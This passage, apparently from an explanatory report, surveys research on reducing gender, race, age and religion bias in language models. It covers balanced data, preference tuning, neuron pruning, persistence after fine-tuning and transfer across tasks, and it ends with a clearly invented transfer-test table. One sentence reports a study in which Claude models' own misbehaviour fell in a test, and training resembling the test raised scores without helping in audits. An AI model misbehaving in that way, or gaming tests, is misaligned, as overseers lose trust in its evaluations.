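A team can try to reduce bias in the agent itself by retraining its model. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned from its training text, so nobody has to add a prompt or an edit each time it runs. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so retraining it to screen applicants more fairly may also change the letters and stories it writes, for better or worse.

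### Balanced and counterfactual examples

Counterfactual data repeats each training example with a trait such as gender swapped. If the original data include a letter praising Daniel's leadership, the team adds the same letter about Sarah, so the examples don't teach the model to link leadership with men. Balanced data controls how often each group appears, for example with 50 stories about male nurses and 50 about female ones. Counterfactual data should mainly affect what a model does when the prompt indicates someone's gender, while balanced data should mainly affect which gender it chooses when the prompt leaves this open.

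Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested balanced data on four small open models. They prompted each model 100 times about each of a range of UK and US occupations, and counted how often the worker was a man or a woman. This table gives the average share of the more common gender in UK occupations when the target was 50%:

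| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 81% | 75% | 84% | 82% |
| Target stated in the prompt | 83% | 82% | 70% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced examples | 58% | 58% | 55% | 57% |
| Preference tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 55% | 55% | 58% | 60% |

Fine-tuning on balanced examples came close to the best possible result, since even a fair coin would average about 54% with 100 answers per occupation. Stating the target in the prompt made three of the four models worse, perhaps because a model that answers one request at a time has no access to its earlier answers.

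Preference tuning shows a model two answers to the same request and trains it to make the better one more likely. After training with the version in the table, direct preference optimization, the model gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. The method suits this problem badly because neither a male nor a female nurse is the better answer, and only the mix across many answers can be right or wrong. If the target is an even split, half of the training pairs prefer the man and half prefer the woman. That explains why the method wouldn't help, but not why it made the results so much worse. Preference tuning might still work for faults that show in a single answer, such as an insulting stereotype.

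Jiang and colleagues' own method adds a special token for each gender. The model picks a token before it writes anything, much like tossing a coin, and then writes an answer to match. Training moves the chance of each token, *p*, towards its target, *p*\*, by reducing a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p*\* log(*p*\* / *p*)

If the target is 50:50 and the model picks the male token 90% of the time, D = 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51. D falls to about 0.02 at 60% and to zero at 50%. Another part of the training rewards answers that fit the chosen token.

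The token method had a larger advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the target was each occupation's real share of men and women. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in those proportions increased the error in three of eight combinations of model and country. For Qwen2.5 7B on US occupations, it raised the average error from 13 to 25 percentage points, while the token method reduced it to 9. The training and test prompts were different wordings about the same occupations, so these results don't show that the balance would extend to a new job. Jiang and colleagues also built a story version of the task, but they claim precise control only for the simpler version.

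### When balanced data only looks fair

A company that trains a model on its own hiring records may also evaluate the model against those records. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Fairness* how this can hide discrimination. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 US job openings. Applicants of different ages had comparable skills, but employers called back 19% of those aged about 30 and 14% of the older ones.

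Sariola and colleagues trained random forests and neural networks, which are simpler than language models, to predict the callbacks. A common remedy is to resample the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. This sometimes seemed to work when the models were judged against the employers' decisions. But those decisions were biased, so the researchers estimated which ones had depended on age and reversed them until the two groups' rates were equal. The models that had seemed fair showed a gap of about 10 percentage points when judged against the corrected decisions.

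The gap is in false positives, meaning the share of applicants who get a callback among those who shouldn't. In the paper's invented example, a model wrongly picks 30 of 100 younger applicants and 20 of 100 older ones, a gap of 10 points. Correcting 20 recorded decisions in each group changes the counts to 45 of 120 and 5 of 80, which widens the gap to 31 points even though the model's choices stay the same.

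Training on corrected decisions reduced the disparity by up to 60% compared with ordinary balancing. But the correction is only an estimate, and it assumes both groups deserve the same callback rate. That assumption is reasonable here because the experimenters made the résumés equivalent, but a company can't make it about real applicants. When Sariola and colleagues made the data less representative, as real hiring records often are, a model that discriminated against older people could appear to discriminate against younger ones. A company that retrains a language model on past decisions should therefore also test it on matched pairs.

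### Pruning the units that respond to a trait

Pruning permanently switches off selected parts of a model. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) looked for neurons, the model's individual units, that respond to traits such as religion. They gave three small models pairs of unfinished sentences, such as one about a Christian applying for a job and the same sentence about a Muslim. They scored each neuron by the average absolute difference between its activations for the two versions, then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, never more than 40 at a time.

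The models' other abilities hardly changed. Llama 3.2 1B kept an average of 99.5% of its original performance on tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. But removing neurons sometimes increased bias. On questions about religion with too little evidence to answer, removing 40 neurons raised the model's bias score from 5.3% to 6.7%, while removing five reduced it to 3.7%. The scores seem to come from about 600 questions, so the reduction would mean that the surplus of stereotyped answers fell from 32 to 22. In the larger Llama 3.2 3B, removing 20 neurons reduced the score from 6.0% to 1.5%. When the questions did contain the answer, the same removal turned that model's bias towards the stereotype into a bias against it.

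The scoring method probably explains this. Suppose one neuron's activation is 0.8 for the Christian and 0.5 for the Muslim, and another's values are reversed. Both score 0.3, even though one may strengthen a stereotype and the other may weaken it. Martra and colleagues propose also recording the direction of each difference, which would let them adjust neurons selectively.

Their results also give reasons to doubt that pruning for one trait or language will work for others. In the two Llama models, only about a quarter to a third of the neurons that responded most strongly in English were also among the strongest in Spanish. In a third model, Salamandra 2B, removing neurons chosen for age shifted the Spanish religion score from −9.7% to −14.8%, further from neutral.

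Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested directly whether pruning generalizes. They asked Llama 3 8B how much to offer a seller for each of ten products, and changed only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices for sellers with Black-sounding names. The researchers removed neurons that had a strong influence on the answers for these names but not for white-sounding ones. They chose the neurons using the same product, the other nine products, or requests about services, activities and finance:

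| Where the pruned neurons came from | Gap in suggested price, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The other nine products | −0.20 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Pruning neurons almost eliminated the gap when the neurons were identified from the same product, but reduced it by only 37% when they came from other situations. Removing attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, worked less well. When the heads came from other situations, the gap shrank only from −0.59 to −0.57.

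Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly specific to each situation, and that the law should therefore hold the companies that deploy models responsible, as well as the developers. Their evidence is good, but the broader versions of the pruning removed only neurons that appeared in all nine lists, so they removed fewer. Some of the weaker effect may come from pruning less rather than from pruning in the wrong place. Removing the same number of neurons each time would separate the two explanations. The check for side effects was also narrow, since it tested only whether the model still suggested plausible prices.

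### Whether a debiased model stays that way

Companies often train an existing model further for their own work, which could undo an earlier remedy. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text rather than writing it. They debiased it on one task, then trained it on another without further debiasing.

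One method penalized the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" when it looked for hate speech. Another trained a second program to guess a trait from the model's internal numbers, and trained the model to make that guess fail. Some of the benefit carried over when the model was then trained on other data. In a large test of false alarms about harmless sentences, the unevenness between groups was 11.5 for a model trained only on posts from the forum Stormfront. It fell to 6.9 when the model was first debiased on posts from the social network Gab, and to 8.3 when the earlier training included no debiasing. The debiasing itself therefore accounts for less than a third of the improvement.

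The remedy worked less well when the task changed more. Jin and colleagues debiased a model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies, then trained it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its gap in accuracy between stereotypical and unstereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for a model that had learned occupations without debiasing and 8.0 for one that had never learned them. Freezing the debiased weights, so that later training could not change them, increased bias in two of three tests.

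*Bias after Prompting*, a more recent study by researchers at Apple, examined whether bias that has not been removed from a model persists when the model is prompted. It compared four models' word probabilities with their answers to ordinary prompts. The task was again to match "he" or "she" to one of two occupations. A model's gender bias for each occupation before prompting closely predicted its bias afterwards, with correlations of at least 0.94. For questions about other traits, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

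Bias can fall substantially even with a correlation this high. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. A plain prompt reduced Llama 3 70B's average bias from 22% to 10%, yet the correlation was still 0.94. Instruction tuning reduced Mistral 7B's average bias less, from 41% to 34%, and left the pattern across occupations almost unchanged. A base model's bias therefore helps to predict which jobs will show bias after tuning, but gives little indication of how much will remain. The pattern also need not hold for other tasks. In the hiring tests by Bone and colleagues, tuning removed nearly all of the penalty against Black applicants in two models.

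Earlier studies often found little connection between a model's bias before fine-tuning and its bias afterward. Many of them used older models and measured bias differently before and after, so they could have missed a real connection.

### Transfer to other traits, tasks and languages

Some remedies seem to carry over to traits they weren't designed for. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to apply techniques that psychologists use against biased thinking. The training examples covered only gender, but bias also fell on the other traits tested. *Open-DeBias* (2025) reports improvements on bias benchmarks that its training didn't cover, though in small models that mainly classify text. Both methods were tested on benchmarks, not on work such as shortlisting applicants.

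The evidence is weaker when the new task is closer to real work. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) applied a remedy developed on one set of programming tasks, without retraining, to 32 others, such as writing programs that allocate housing. The share of biased programs fell from 60.0% to 54.4%, and the programs used relevant information slightly more often. If each percentage comes from 320 programs, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of 2, so the improvement could be due to chance.

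Even a real reduction in bias on a second task doesn't prove that a remedy acted on the same bias in both tasks. Nguyen and Tan used the directions that represented race in their hiring task to edit a model's university admissions decisions. The edit reduced bias, but copying one applicant's values along these directions to another changed the decisions almost at random. The edit may therefore have reduced bias by disturbing something other than the model's representation of race.

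Tasks can also require different kinds of fairness. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, point out that a model whose language is free of stereotypes can still give groups unequal results when it makes predictions from tables of personal data, because the groups may differ in income or other details. One of their remedies trains 50 adjustable tokens at the start of the prompt, with a penalty equal to the difference between the two groups' chances of a positive prediction, which pushes the model towards equal outcomes. A tester who wants identical treatment, or accurate portrayals in fiction, has no reason to expect the same training to help.

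Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, came close to directly comparing deciding with writing. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o the 70 scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, in English and Dutch, and had the models either make a decision or summarize the request. In the decisions, both models tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans. Huijzer and Chen then tried several anti-bias instructions on both tasks. The best one, which combined rules about equality, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance, reduced the gap between the highest and lowest groups by an average of 27% across models and languages.

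To test the summaries, Huijzer and Chen masked the demographic words and asked the models to make the same decision from the remaining text. Only one comparison showed a significant difference, which could easily be chance given how many they made. The summaries had so little bias that the instructions had nothing to reduce, so the experiment can't show whether the remedy transfers. The comparison between English and Dutch was more informative. The same groups generally did well in both languages, but the gaps were often larger in Dutch, so a remedy that is sufficient in English may leave a noticeable gap in other languages.

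No published experiment seems to have measured how a remedy built for workplace decisions affects fiction, or the reverse. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) has a suitable design, since it tests fine-tuned models on both hiring recommendations and stories about named characters, but its main subject is how models pick up bias from training examples that other models wrote.

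Research on training suggests that its effects can carry over to other tasks, but not reliably. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a very different test. Training on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits. The study isn't about demographic bias, but it is a reason to test a remedy on tasks unlike its training examples.

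### A transfer test

Suppose a company has retrained a model on balanced résumés because the model favoured men in screening. The team has already measured the original model on four tasks, and it finishes adjusting the fix before testing it on any task besides screening. It then measures the retrained model and an untouched copy of the original on the same four tasks. Any change in the untouched copy's results since the first measurement must come from something other than the retraining, such as chance or an update to the judge model.

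The numbers below are invented. All gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means a higher figure for men.

| Task and measure | Before | Untouched copy, after | Fixed copy, after | Effect of the fix (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: share of applicants interviewed | 9 | 8 | 2 | −6 (−10 to −2) |
| Letters: share of agentic sentences | 10 | 11 | 9 | −2 (−4 to 0) |
| Stories: share of managers | 10 | 12 | 30 | +18 (12 to 24) |
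| Delegated choices: share of users for whom the agent negotiates a price | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 (−3 to 5) |

The effect is the fixed copy's gap minus the untouched copy's gap. The intervals assume 2,000 men and 2,000 women for each copy and task, or 2,000 stories about a manager.

The fix removed three-quarters of the screening gap. Letters improved slightly, but that could be chance. The fix did serious harm in stories, where the share of managers who are men rose from 56% to 65%. The delegated choices had almost no gap before retraining, so, like the summaries in Huijzer and Chen's study, they can reveal new harm but not a benefit. The team should replace them with errands on which the original model is clearly biased.

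The team needs to report the sign of each gap as well as its size. If the fix had changed the screening gap from 8 points in favour of men to 8 in favour of women, a table of absolute sizes would show no effect. The team also needs to check the quality of the work on each task.

Any retraining might have altered the stories, so comparison with an untouched copy can't show whether the balanced examples caused the changes. The team can test this by retraining another copy on the same number of résumés without balancing them. If 65% of the managers in that copy's stories are also men, the balancing isn't the cause. The test is worth repeating in each language the agent uses, and with a judge and demographic signals that weren't used to develop the fix.

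In this example, a company that uses the model only for screening could reasonably adopt the fix. A company whose marketing staff also use the model to write stories could keep the original for them and use the retrained copy only for screening. It would then have to maintain two models and repeat the tests whenever either one changed.
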